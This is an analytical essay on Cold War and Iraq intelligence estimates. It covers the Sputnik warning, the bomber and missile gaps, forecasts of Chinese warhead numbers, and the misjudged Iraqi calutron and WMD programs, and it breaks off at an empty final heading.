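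Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, was more candid about what had surprised the government. He told the same meeting that Washington had always thought the Soviets could orbit a satellite, but that they were more advanced in long-range rocketry than the Americans had supposed.

The public knew much less, but it had been warned. Soviet scientists had talked about their satellite for two years, and in the summer of 1957 one of them told the Soviet press that the launch would come in the next few months. An American who believed the Soviet announcements would have expected a satellite between July 1957 and December 1958. The March estimate, which drew on secret evidence, narrowed this to the first third of that period. The public did not have the judgment of American experts that the Soviet claims were credible.

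People also feared that a rocket that could put a satellite in orbit might soon be able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Eisenhower conceded that Sputnik proved the Soviets had very powerful rockets, but he said the satellite itself did not raise his apprehensions "one iota." He knew about America's own secret missile work, and U-2 flights had suggested that the Soviets were not far ahead. The press and the public did not know this, and his reassurances persuaded few of them.

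### Why the Soviet Union was first

The Soviet Union had a large rocket ready because it had worked on ballistic missiles continuously since the war. At his news conference, Eisenhower said that American engineers had at first preferred missiles that fly like aircraft. A long-range ballistic missile had not looked worth the cost until atomic bombs improved, and the United States did not pursue one seriously until about 1953. The Soviets also used their missile to launch the satellite. Dulles thought combining the two programs helped explain how quickly the Soviets had moved.

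The Americans could probably have launched a much smaller satellite at about the same time. In 1955 the Army had proposed using the Redstone missile it had already developed. The administration chose the Navy's Vanguard instead, although two of its stages were still under development and it would be ready a year later than the Army's rocket. Vanguard was unclassified and promised better scientific instruments. Choosing it would also keep military secrets out of a public program and avoid delaying the higher-priority missiles.

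Eisenhower had another reason to prefer an openly scientific satellite. He wanted to establish that a country's satellites were free to pass over other countries, so that American reconnaissance satellites could later do the same. The Soviets set that precedent for him with Sputnik. Quarles told the council on 10 October that it had crossed almost every country on earth and that none had protested.

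The better instruments made the program more expensive and did not bring the launch forward. By the meeting of 10 May 1957, the estimated cost had risen from $15–20 million to $110 million. Eisenhower complained that the scientists were "gold-plating" the satellite before anyone had shown that one could orbit. He pointed out that national prestige depended on reaching orbit, not on the instruments, but he continued the program at its existing scale. The minutes record no proposal to speed it up. After Sputnik, the Army was allowed to attempt a launch, and its rocket put the first American satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958. Vanguard put its first satellite into orbit on 17 March.

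The American choice of launcher therefore explains much of the Soviet lead in time, but not the difference in weight. Sputnik weighed 184 pounds, while the planned Vanguard satellite weighed 21. The Army's rocket might have put a satellite in orbit before Sputnik, but the Americans had no rocket ready that was as powerful as the Soviet one.

### American experience as a guide

The estimators relied openly on American experience. In the foreword to the 1955 estimate, they said they had based earlier missile forecasts partly on "extrapolation from our own guided missile experience." They used American experience again in March 1957, when they had no direct evidence that the Soviets were developing an ICBM. In a 1959 *National Intelligence Estimate* on Soviet missiles and space programs, the agencies still gave it "considerable weight" because they lacked better information.

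In one respect the estimators seem to have pictured a program like their own. In 1955 they wrote that the Soviets could do most of the work on a satellite without interfering much with their missiles, and in March 1957 they expected the satellite program to help the Soviets develop an ICBM. Both judgments fit the American arrangement, in which the satellite had its own rocket. The Soviets instead used the ICBM to launch the satellite. But if this was mirror imaging, the analysts corrected it when evidence arrived. By May the CIA's current-intelligence office was linking the activity at Tyuratam to a satellite launch on an ICBM.

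The assumption also did little harm to the forecast date, since the agencies still expected a Soviet capability in 1957. It may have contributed more to their underestimate of Soviet rocketry. In 1954 Bissell had judged the two countries about equally able to launch a satellite. After Sputnik, a panel of missile experts told the CIA that American experience was two to three years behind. The panel recommended closer ties between the agency and American missile contractors. These ties would improve the agency's technical knowledge, but they would also make it rely even more on American experience, which was behind that of the Soviets.

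Doubts about Sputnik's weight are weaker evidence of mirror imaging. Eisenhower told the council that someone had supposedly misplaced a decimal point. Moving it one place would give 18.4 pounds, close to the weight of the American satellite. But the suggestion came from a Soviet academician, through the president of the American National Academy of Sciences, and nobody else at the meeting seemed inclined to question the figure Dulles had given.

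American leaders also did not assume that the Soviets shared their relaxed attitude to being first. The March estimate predicted that the Soviets would try to win, and Quarles confirmed afterwards that winning had been a prime Soviet objective. Public surprise probably came more from a general belief in American superiority, like the disdain for Soviet industry before the atomic bomb, than from any idea about which rocket Soviet engineers would use.

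### The CIA's account of its own record

Ryan, a CIA analyst, and Keeley, of the agency's History Staff, concluded that the case was an intelligence success. They published in the CIA's own journal to accompany the agency's release of Sputnik documents. Vince Houghton, a historian of atomic intelligence, told Code and Dagger (*CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents*) that he was somewhat skeptical, because agencies sometimes produce such accounts to protect themselves.

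Readers need not trust the authors to rely on the most important documents. The government had declassified both joint estimates by 1995, and their dates and wording show that the agencies foresaw a Soviet satellite and thought one possible in 1957. The minutes of 10 May show that Eisenhower heard about the Soviet program months before the launch. The documents also show that the agencies had not predicted a launch date.

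The CIA's defense is weaker where it goes beyond them. The CIA states on its page for the released documents that its scientific office reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. The title of an article that month referred to preparations for an "early launching," but the text was tentative, and on 5 July Dulles wrote that information about the timing was "very sketchy." The transcript of Eisenhower's news conference also shows that he alluded to foreknowledge when the reporter asked him directly, although Ryan and Keeley write that he did not, apart from mentioning the Rome meeting.

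They support their picture of a calm, well-informed president with the memories of two of his aides, one of whom spoke in 2000, but these are much weaker evidence than the minutes. Houghton thinks it is unclear whether Eisenhower foresaw the public-relations damage, and suggests that his grasp of the larger situation may have kept him from seeing it. Eisenhower's answer on 9 October partly supports this. He said that he and his advisers had discussed the "great psychological advantage" of a satellite more than once but had seen no reason to grow hysterical about it, so he knew the argument but gave it too little weight.

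### Failed estimates and failed communication

The public's shock in October 1957 is not evidence that the March estimate was wrong, because the estimate was secret. Its distribution list named the White House, the National Security Council and five other government bodies, but not Congress. Better evidence or better assumptions can correct an estimate that misleads its readers, but even a correct estimate leaves people who never see it just as likely to be surprised.

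It is hard to establish who in Congress received the warning. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said that the CIA had kept senior members fully informed. But a CIA memorandum of January 1958 listed eight briefings on Soviet missiles to two committees in 1956 and 1957, and the records of those briefings did not mention the satellite estimate. Representative William Minshall, who accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch," had probably not been told about the estimate.

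An estimate can also reach the right people and fail to convince them. If Page's story is true, this happened inside the CIA, when White dismissed information because of where it came from. Eisenhower, by contrast, seems to have believed the estimate and decided that being second was acceptable. Better intelligence would not have changed that decision unless it had also changed his view of the consequences of being second.

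A correct estimate may still rest on weak evidence. The *Validity Study of NIE 11-6-54* (1957), written nine days after the March estimate, called firm evidence on Soviet missiles "extremely meager" and warned that agreement between successive estimates did not prove them valid. The CIA's own post-mortem found that the March estimate rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts. In 1961 Scoville told trainee officers that the agency had "guessed right, but still did not succeed," and that more facts would have made its warnings more credible.

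The government had facts that might have calmed the public. In November 1957 Dulles advised Eisenhower to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but the president refused. As a result, no public evidence contradicted politicians who claimed that the Soviets were far ahead in missiles. The agencies' own forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were soon much too high.

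## Counting Soviet bombers and missiles from production capacity

In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four by then. The agencies had already made a similar mistake about heavy bombers, which could reach the United States from Soviet bases. Americans called the supposed Soviet leads the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap." In both cases, analysts predicted what the Soviet Union would build from what it could build or what they thought it needed.

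### The forecasts and the later record

The figures in the table are Garthoff's, except those for the February 1960 estimate, which come from a CIA history, Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*.

| Estimate made | Weapon | Forecast | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | Heavy bombers | 700–800 | Never more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers |
| 1954 | Refueling tankers | 850 by 1959 | About 70 |
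| 1956 | Refueling tankers | 350–400 by 1960–61 | About 70 |
| December 1957 | Intercontinental missiles | 100 by mid-1959, up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 in 1961 |
| February 1960 | Intercontinental missiles on launchers | 140–200 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Intercontinental missiles on launchers | 350–450 by mid-1963 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Intercontinental missiles | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | Leveled off at 209 in 1963–65 |

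Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, counts two Soviet missiles deployed by the end of 1960, while Parkinson and Potter count four launchers by the middle of that year. Both counts are far below the forecasts.

Garthoff also cites an August 1960 estimate that allowed for up to 700 missiles by mid-1963. Parkinson and Potter explain that 700 was the Air Force's figure. The agencies could not agree, so they printed three possible programs of 200, 400 and 700 missiles, the smallest of which was still more than twice the real number. The director of the CIA judged 400 the closest to the truth.

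### Bombers and assumed requirements

Garthoff blames the bomber forecast on thin information about Soviet aviation and mistaken assumptions about Soviet "requirements," the forces that American analysts thought the Soviet Union needed. He does not trace it to a count of factories.

The agencies forecast 850 Soviet tankers, although the Soviet Air Force had no experience of refueling in the air. The Soviet Union had many medium bombers, which could not fly to most of the United States and back without refueling. An analyst who assumed that Soviet planners wanted to use them against America would conclude that they needed hundreds of tankers. The United States did use its own bombers this way. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Herbert York, 1986*, the physicist recalls that only a few of the 2,000 American strategic bombers of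 the early 1950s had intercontinental range. The others relied on refueling and advanced bases. It seems that the analysts expected the Soviets to do the same, when Soviet planners were not trying to send medium bombers to America and back.

Soviet planners were more concerned with Europe and Asia. In October 1963 the agencies counted 940 to 975 medium bombers and tankers in the Soviet long-range force but only 180 to 205 heavy ones, according to *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, an NIE that the State Department later published. They judged the force much better suited to targets in Europe and Asia than to intercontinental attack. From 1954 to 1957 they had overestimated the number of heavy bombers and underestimated the number of medium ones, which Soviet aircraft factories had been busy building.

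The CIA at first accepted the Air Force's bomber projections. Its analysts then studied the Soviet aircraft plants in detail, using photographs from U-2 spy planes and other technical intelligence. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the CIA's estimates, recalled in an interview for the same 1986 series that the expected bombers were not appearing in Soviet air force units and did not seem to be coming out of the factories. By 1958 the agencies had largely abandoned the idea of a bomber gap. In February 1960 they forecast 150 heavy bombers for mid-1961, which Garthoff gives as the Soviet maximum. Studying the factories corrected the error because analysts could now see how many aircraft the plants were producing.

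### The Gaither panel's calculation

In 1957 President Eisenhower asked a panel under H. Rowan Gaither, a San Francisco lawyer, to study how well the United States could withstand a nuclear attack. York, who then directed the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, and the engineer Jerome Wiesner worked on the panel's figures for Soviet missiles.

In popular accounts such as Nye's *This flawed government report triggered nuclear panic in Cold War* (2022), the two analysts used Soviet factory floor space to estimate how many rockets the country could build in a year. They assumed that the Soviets would give most of the space to missiles, supply enough labor and materials, and build as efficiently as Americans. On those assumptions, the Soviet Union could produce thousands of missiles within a few years, or at least one a day. Nye adds that Soviet factories seemed to make strangely few consumer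 goods, which suggested that they were either very unproductive or making something in secret. If the analysts assumed secret production, they treated a sign of poor output as evidence of missiles.

Nye names no source for the floor-space calculation, and York's recollections confirm only part of it. About thirty years later, York called the estimate "quite wrong," according to a passage from Annie Jacobsen's *The Pentagon's Brain* (2015) that the blog *BLUF (bottle line up front)* (2022) transcribes. He said he had known only a little about the Soviet missile program and nothing about Soviet industry, and had therefore combined "worst-case analysis and mirror imaging." In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he said the panel "went overboard" on Soviet capabilities. He did not mention floor space in that interview or in the 1986 one.

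Wiesner recalled a different method in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986*. He says the panel asked the CIA when the Soviets would have an operational force, assuming the missile they had just tested was a prototype. The CIA answered that they could have several hundred or more within a few years "if they wanted to." The panel may have used both methods, but several hundred is far fewer than thousands. The floor-space story is plausible and fits York's confession, but it is unconfirmed.

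### From capacity to output

Whoever did the calculation, it left out several terms. An analyst who knows how many missiles a set of factories could make in a year still has to estimate three fractions:

output = capacity × share assigned × utilization × yield

The share assigned is the fraction of factory space given to this missile rather than to aircraft, other rockets or tractors. Utilization is the output of that space as a fraction of what it could produce without shortages of parts, workers and power. Yield is the fraction of finished missiles that pass inspection. The formula applies only if the country's leaders decide to build the missile in quantity; otherwise, output for deployment is zero.

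Suppose a country has enough factory space to build 500 missiles a year. It assigns 30 percent of the space to missiles and runs that space at half its potential, and 70 percent of the missiles pass inspection. Output is 500 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 52 missiles a year. This is nearly 90 percent below capacity, even though none of the three fractions is extreme.

Outsiders rarely know the fractions that well. If the share could be from 0.2 to 0.5, utilization from 0.4 to 0.8 and yield from 0.5 to 0.9, output could be from 20 to 180. A photograph of the factory roof narrows only the first term in the formula. An analyst who reports 500 has set all three fractions to one, which is the worst case for each.

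The decision to build needs separate treatment because it is all or nothing. If an analyst thinks there is an even chance that the leaders will order production, the average forecast in this example is 26 missiles a year. But the country will make either about 52 or none, so a forecast of 26 will be wrong either way. It is better to report both outcomes and their probabilities.

In the Soviet case, the decision mattered most. Four missiles out of a forecast 500 is 0.8 percent. For industrial losses alone to explain that, the share, utilization and yield would all have to be 0.2. But Soviet industry was making the missile well enough for repeated firings at the test range and for satellite launches.

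### Capability and intention in the missile estimates

The agencies wrote in December 1957 that the Soviet missile program had an extremely high priority and might already be a crash program. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced that his country had organized mass production of intercontinental missiles. CIA analysts had found only limited new evidence that winter, but in a June 1959 paper they accepted his claim as fact.

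The February 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, also published by the State Department, was more careful. Parkinson and Potter report that the estimators tied the low end of their range to the output of one missile plant and the high end to two. In the foreword, the estimators say they also calculated how many missiles the Soviets would need for various purposes. They found that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would give the Soviets a very good chance of severely damaging the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force. But the Soviets could reach that number only with a crash program, and the estimators saw no sign of one, so they settled on 140 to 200.

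Calculations of this kind depend heavily on how well the missile works. Suppose each missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying the base it is aimed at. Four missiles then give a 94 percent chance of destroying it, so an attack on 100 bases takes 400 missiles. If the chance per missile is 70 percent, two missiles give a 91 percent chance, and 200 are enough. An analyst can therefore halve the forecast with no new information about Soviet production. The estimators warned that their figures were "especially sensitive" to such assumptions.

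The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented. He thought the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and would have 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963 and 880 a year later. The agencies generally agreed that Soviet industry could build the force he expected for 1961 and 1962. Their dispute was over what Soviet leaders wanted, so better measurements of factories could not have settled it.

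York recalls that American planners had a force of 1,000 missiles in mind as early as 1952 and 1953. The United States already had about 2,000 bombers, so 100 missiles seemed too few and 10,000 too expensive. By his account, planners chose 1,000 because it was a "nice round number", not because they had derived it from a list of targets. Wiesner recalls that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, later defended 1,000 as the fewest he could request from Congress after the talk of a missile gap. If a round number and politics did so much to determine the size of the American force, there was little reason to expect that a calculation of targets would reveal the size of the Soviet one.

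Officials also changed what they were forecasting. According to Thielmann, the earlier public figures compared what the Soviet Union could deploy with what the United States planned to deploy. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, then the secretary of defense, told Congress that earlier figures had "dealt with theoretical Soviet capability" and that the new one was for the probable Soviet program. The change was sensible, but it lowered the forecast in an election year. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing that month by asking why the basis for the forecast had changed. Dulles, the CIA's director, insisted that better evidence also accounted for the lower number. In June 1961 the State Department's intelligence chief suggested avoiding the confusion by reporting both the largest force the Soviets could have and the force they probably had.

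### The decision the estimators missed

The missile the Soviets had tested in August 1957, which Americans called the SS-6, was a poor weapon, though it made an excellent space rocket. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed an enormous amount of support equipment, and burned a supercooled propellant that crews could not leave in the missile for long. Wiesner adds that it stood above ground, where an attack could easily destroy it, and took several hours to prepare for launch. Soviet leaders decided to put only a handful into service and wait for a second-generation missile, the SS-7, which was smaller and used propellants that could stay in its tanks.

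In August 1959 CIA officials asked an advisory panel of missile experts, led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, whether the Soviets were testing more than one generation of missile and whether some of the supposed missile tests were really work on space rockets. The experts saw continued SS-6 tests and no evidence of a successor. They considered almost every question that would have exposed their mistake, but they did not doubt that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6. Parkinson and Potter call this an analytical mistake made on the strongest evidence available. The assumption may also have seemed natural to Americans because their own first intercontinental missile, Atlas, became operational that September.

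In November 1958 the panel had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by the following July, but by August the Soviets had made only 15. The panel correctly concluded that the program's pace was "deliberate". It also concluded that the only short-term possibility was a deployment of about 10 missiles. But it still assumed that the program was heading for a large SS-6 force, and it allowed for 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

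The agencies also disagreed about a long pause in Soviet missile testing in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the Soviets had stopped to fix problems. The Air Force thought they had stopped because the missile worked and was already going into service. By 1961 the agencies accepted that the pause had been a sign of trouble.

The pause alone could not show which reading was right, since either would explain it. But Dulles told senators in January 1960 that 15 of the 21 successful Soviet flights of at least 3,500 nautical miles had taken place in 1959. That much testing after the pause fits an unfinished missile somewhat better, although armed forces also fire finished missiles for practice. If the Air Force was right, there should also have been launch sites.

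In 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites, many of them from a closely held Air Force list. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, rated four other sites possible and none probable, left twelve undetermined, and judged the rest doubtful or worse. Two CIA officers, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, also asked American contractors what deploying missiles involved. From the answers, they calculated that a Soviet force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. They concluded that analysts should have seen far more traces of such an effort.

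Proctor and Inlow used American experience better than the Gaither panel did. They took a proposed number of missiles and worked out what evidence a force of that size should leave. They could then look for that evidence, and failing to find it counted against the number. The Soviets might have built more cheaply than Americans, but not so cheaply that a force of 500 would leave almost no trace.

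### What the photographs settled

The Air Force replied that U-2 planes had not covered large areas of the Soviet Union, and York agrees that nobody could prove there were no missiles in such a vast and closed country. But even partial coverage can be strong evidence against a large force. Suppose the planes had photographed a fifth of the places where launch sites might be. The chance of missing all of 20 randomly scattered sites would be 0.8 to the 20th power, or about 1 percent, while the chance of missing a single site would be 80 percent. The sites were not scattered at random, and the Soviets were trying to hide them, so the real evidence was weaker than in this example. Still, each failed search should have reduced belief in hundreds of missiles much more than belief in four.

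On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile launch sites, including Plesetsk and Yur'ya, where they were in fact building launch sites. That ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. In August the new Corona program returned the first usable satellite photographs of the country, and in December another Corona satellite photographed the missile site at Plesetsk. By the summer of 1961 analysts had identified two launch complexes and could see that the Soviets were deploying the SS-7 missile.

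Other evidence pointed the same way. A second-generation missile had exploded at Tyuratam in October 1960, and analysts gradually worked out from unusual flights and agents' reports that a new type was being tested. In May 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the Soviet missile force was practically nonexistent and that Khrushchev was bluffing. Parkinson and Potter think his word alone would not have ended the belief in a missile gap, but it supported what the photographs were beginning to show. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high but low enough to end the dispute.

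The photographs later showed that much of the missile effort had gone into weapons aimed at Europe. By October 1963 the agencies had identified about 675 launch positions for missiles that could reach Europe but not the United States, and estimated that only 105 to 120 launchers for intercontinental missiles were operational. They admitted they still had difficulty understanding why the Soviets had built so much against Europe. As with the bombers, the analysts had misjudged how much of the Soviet effort was directed at the United States.

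### China's tunnels

Fifty years later, a group outside government made a similar inference about China. Chinese media had reported in 2009 that the country's missile force had dug about 5,000 kilometers of tunnels. Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official teaching at Georgetown University, spent three years studying the tunnels with his students. In November 2011 the Washington Post reported that they had suggested China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris, who track nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, put the stockpile at about 240.

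Tunnel length is a much worse guide to the size of an arsenal than factory space. A plant's size limits how many missiles it can make, but no engineering rule links a kilometer of tunnel to a number of warheads. A country with few missiles may even dig more tunnel for each one, because each loss in a first attack would matter more. Critics such as Hui Zhang, a physicist at Harvard, argued that the tunnels were there to protect a small force.

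Plutonium supply also gave the critics a better limit. Outside estimates put China's military stock at roughly 2 tons, enough for 400 to 500 warheads at 4 or 5 kilograms each, far short of 3,000. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced claims of a very large stockpile to an unsupported internet post from 1995. Karber answered that neither he nor his critics knew how many warheads China had. That is a fair defense of studying the tunnels, but it does not support the figure of 3,000. China has never published its total, so the estimates cannot be fully checked, but in 2020 the US Defense Department put the stockpile in the low 200s.

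### When capacity is a fair guide

Capacity can set an upper limit, as the plutonium figure shows. If every warhead needs at least 4 kilograms of plutonium and a country has 2 tons, it cannot have more than 500 warheads, whatever its leaders want. The limit holds only if the estimate of the stock is sound. A hidden reactor would make the limit too low, just as undiscovered uranium mines had made the American limits on early Soviet bomb production too low. Analysts should look for the input that is hardest to hide or replace, and they should report the result as a maximum.

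Capacity also helps with forecasting when analysts can see some of the output. A launch site takes many months to build, so the number under construction is a good guide to the number that will be ready a year later. In October 1963 the agencies could see about 220 intercontinental missile launchers, finished or under construction, at 18 complexes. They forecast 205 to 235 operational launchers for mid-1964, and Garthoff's figure is 209. For mid-1965 they forecast 250 to 350, assuming that the Soviets would soon start building more, but the number stayed at 209.

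## Iraq's weapons programs as inspectors found them in 1991 and after 2003

Before the Gulf War of 1991, American intelligence agencies missed most of Iraq's large nuclear program. In October 2002 they made the opposite error, describing nuclear, chemical and biological programs that Iraq no longer had. Historians can check these errors more closely than errors about Soviet programs, because inspectors searched Iraq's plants, read its documents and questioned its staff after both the 1991 war and the 2003 invasion.

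### The calutrons

The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) reports that in November 1990 U.S. intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because analysts had detected no formal, coordinated program. The ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War required Iraq to declare its weapons programs and admit inspectors. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), by Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, puts the nuclear workforce at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

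The program relied mainly on electromagnetic isotope separation. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. A machine called a calutron sends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more tightly. The path's radius is proportional to the square root of the atom's mass, so the two radii differ by about 0.6 percent. In Iraq's larger machines, where the path had a radius of one meter, the two isotopes would land about 13 millimeters apart after half a circle.

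The method is slow because every atom has to travel in the beam. At the Iraqi design current of 150 milliamps, with the machine running 55 percent of the time, one beam could deliver at most about 46 grams of uranium-235 a year. A bomb takes roughly 15 kilograms, which would require more than 300 beams operating at that rate for a year. Stronger beams tend to spread, which makes the isotopes harder to separate. The Americans used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb but had serious trouble scaling them up and turned to other methods after the war. They then declassified most of the technical information because they no longer considered it critical, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

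Iraq, by contrast, had cheap hydroelectric power, much of it idle, and any research laboratory could buy the materials and components for calutrons without an export license. Iraqi officials told inspectors they had rejected another method, gaseous diffusion, partly because buying the equipment would attract attention. Their engineers started from the published American data and added microprocessors, fiber optics and computer-assisted manufacturing. Davis and Kay credit these changes with allowing the machines to run more than half the time, and think outsiders misjudged calutrons partly by not allowing for such improvements.

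During the war, American planners thought a complex at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, might be a missile factory or a centrifuge plant. Centrifuges separate uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. When inspectors arrived in May 1991, they found a hall measuring 80 by 120 meters, flanked by more than a hundred one-megawatt transformers, but neither a missile factory nor a centrifuge plant. During their visit, an Iraqi defector said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project.

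Satellite photographs meanwhile showed Iraqis burying, digging up and moving large metal discs. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), photo interpreters traced the discs to a military compound near Fallujah, where inspectors arrived unannounced on 28 June. Guards refused to let the inspectors in but let some climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove 30 kilometers around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. The discs were magnet poles for calutrons, and Iraq soon declared the program.

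The hall at Tarmiya was designed for 70 separators, of which eight had been running and 17 were being assembled. The finished plant could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. But in one of the eight machines, the beams had reached only about 100 milliamps and were available 15 to 25 percent of the time. If the others did no better, the plant was working at 2 to 3.5 percent of its design capacity. It had produced some 600 grams of uranium averaging 4 percent uranium-235, far too little for a bomb. Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, but they say they do not know whether all 70 separators would have worked as designed.

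Davis and Kay call the failure to consider calutrons a major error by intelligence agencies, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and independent experts. Some experts still found the program hard to believe after inspectors had begun to uncover it. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, American analysts discounted calutrons because the United States had found them slow and inefficient in the 1940s, and most experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges. The misreading of Tarmiya fits this explanation well, since the Americans had noticed the site but misunderstood its purpose. In a form of mirror imaging, the analysts projected the preferences of modern American engineers, who had better methods available than the Americans who built calutrons in 1943.

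The assumption about method explains only part of why outsiders missed the program. Iraq also had an ambitious centrifuge program, as experts expected, and outsiders had failed to notice how much Western equipment it had bought. The IAEA inspected only nuclear material that Iraq declared. Davis and Kay add that American support for Iraq in its war with Iran may have made concealment easier. At least one outsider, Gsponer (2001), says in *Iraq's calutrons* that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq had decided on calutrons. But he did not write his report until 1995, and Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had begun exploring the method in 1982.

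### The October 2002 estimate

In 2002, U.S. intelligence agencies wrote a National Intelligence Estimate called *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, searched for those programs. The WMD Commission later compared the estimate with what the group found.

| Program | October 2002 estimate | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
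|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its program and would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade (moderate confidence) | No attempt to rebuild after 1991, and a steadily declining ability to do so |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile plants to make more (high confidence) | Iraq destroyed its weapons, and probably its remaining bulk agent, in 1991 and 1992; no mobile plants |
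| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably had up to 500 metric tons of agent | No substantial stocks and no credible sign of production after 1991 |

The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles with longer ranges than the United Nations allowed, but the commission found almost nothing else that they got right.

### Weapons inferred from gaps and purchases

The agencies had little direct evidence, so their analysts started from Iraq's history. A country's stock of a chemical or biological agent is what it has made minus what it has used, destroyed or allowed to decay. Iraq had declared large past production but could not account for all of it, and analysts supposed it had probably hidden some of the rest. Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons without supervision, and only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew of some of his decisions to destroy stocks. Unrecorded destruction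 leaves the same gap in the accounts as a hidden stockpile. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggests that the agencies may also have failed to track how far the weapons left over from 1991 had deteriorated.

After UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, analysts could no longer tell whether activity at dual-use plants, which could serve civilian or military purposes, was related to weapons. They had no reliable evidence that Iraq was making biological agents again. They reasoned from its capacity and the opportunity created by the inspectors' absence that it would probably expand its biological work, and in 1999 they wrote that it was "revitalizing" the program. The nuclear analysts were more careful. In 1999 they noted that Iraq had a greater opportunity for secret research, but as late as December 2000 they reported that it did not seem to have taken major steps toward rebuilding its nuclear program.

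Much of the nuclear case in 2002 was based on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools. A centrifuge plant would need all of these, but other factories use them too. The agencies had no evidence that Iraq had obtained them, and their sources linked the magnets to missiles. The agencies also wrote that many workers at a planned magnet factory had come from the old centrifuge program, but those workers had worked on calutrons.

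American intelligence agencies went from writing that Iraq could have biological weapons to writing that it had them, largely on the word of an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. Between January 2000 and September 2001, they circulated almost 100 reports from him about mobile plants for making biological weapons. He had made the plants up. A foreign intelligence service was questioning him and would not give the Americans direct access. The commission thinks CIA analysts gave him too much weight because his stories matched what they already believed.

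### The aluminum tubes

The nuclear judgment depended mainly on aluminum tubes. In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of them, made of a strong alloy called 7075-T6, and it later obtained samples from a seized shipment. The CIA thought they were for centrifuge rotors, the cylinders that spin the gas. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's nuclear specialists, thought they were for the bodies of 81-millimeter artillery rockets. Everyone agreed that the tubes could be made to work in a centrifuge. The disagreement was over which use they suited better, and the answer depended on whose rockets and centrifuges analysts compared them with.

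The Army's experts on conventional weapons, at the National Ground Intelligence Center, supported the CIA's view that the tubes were for centrifuges. They thought a rocket maker would not use this alloy, such thick walls or such tight tolerances (the permitted deviations from a specified size). But they were relying on a general idea of how people make rockets, and did not know the tolerances of Iraq's own rocket, the Italian rocket it was copied from, or comparable American ones. Fourteen countries, including Russia and Switzerland, used the same alloy in their rockets. Iraq's own rockets had used tubes with exactly the same dimensions in 1996, and the Department of Energy had published those dimensions in August 2001. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket. The agency refused, saying it already knew the tubes were for centrifuges.

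The Department of Energy compared the tubes with those in the modern European centrifuge that Iraq had copied before 1991, which could separate four to five times as much as a machine made from these tubes. With the tubes, Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make one bomb a year, and it was ordering enough for 100,000 to 150,000. The department pointed out that no country newly seeking a bomb had ever run that many. The CIA compared the tubes with two older designs, one of which Iraq had tried before the Gulf War. It argued that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was far from the best.

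The Department of Energy was right about the tubes, even though it argued, much as experts had before 1991, that Iraq would not choose such an inefficient route to a bomb. The CIA argued that Iraq might, which was the lesson of the calutrons. Avoiding mirror imaging was a good reason to keep centrifuges on the list of possibilities, but not to think them more likely than rockets. To judge which was more likely, the CIA needed to compare the tubes with the rockets Iraq was actually making, which they matched perfectly.

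The tight tolerances remained puzzling until the Iraq Survey Group interviewed the engineers. The rockets had been inaccurate, and the head of military industry was demanding quick results. The engineers had no time to find the cause, so they tightened the specifications and hoped that would help. Some of them did it to look effective. This explanation doesn't fully fit the evidence, because shortly before the war Iraq was accepting poorer, domestically made tubes. But the group found no sign that anyone was designing a centrifuge around 81-millimeter tubes.

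### The effect of the miss in 1991

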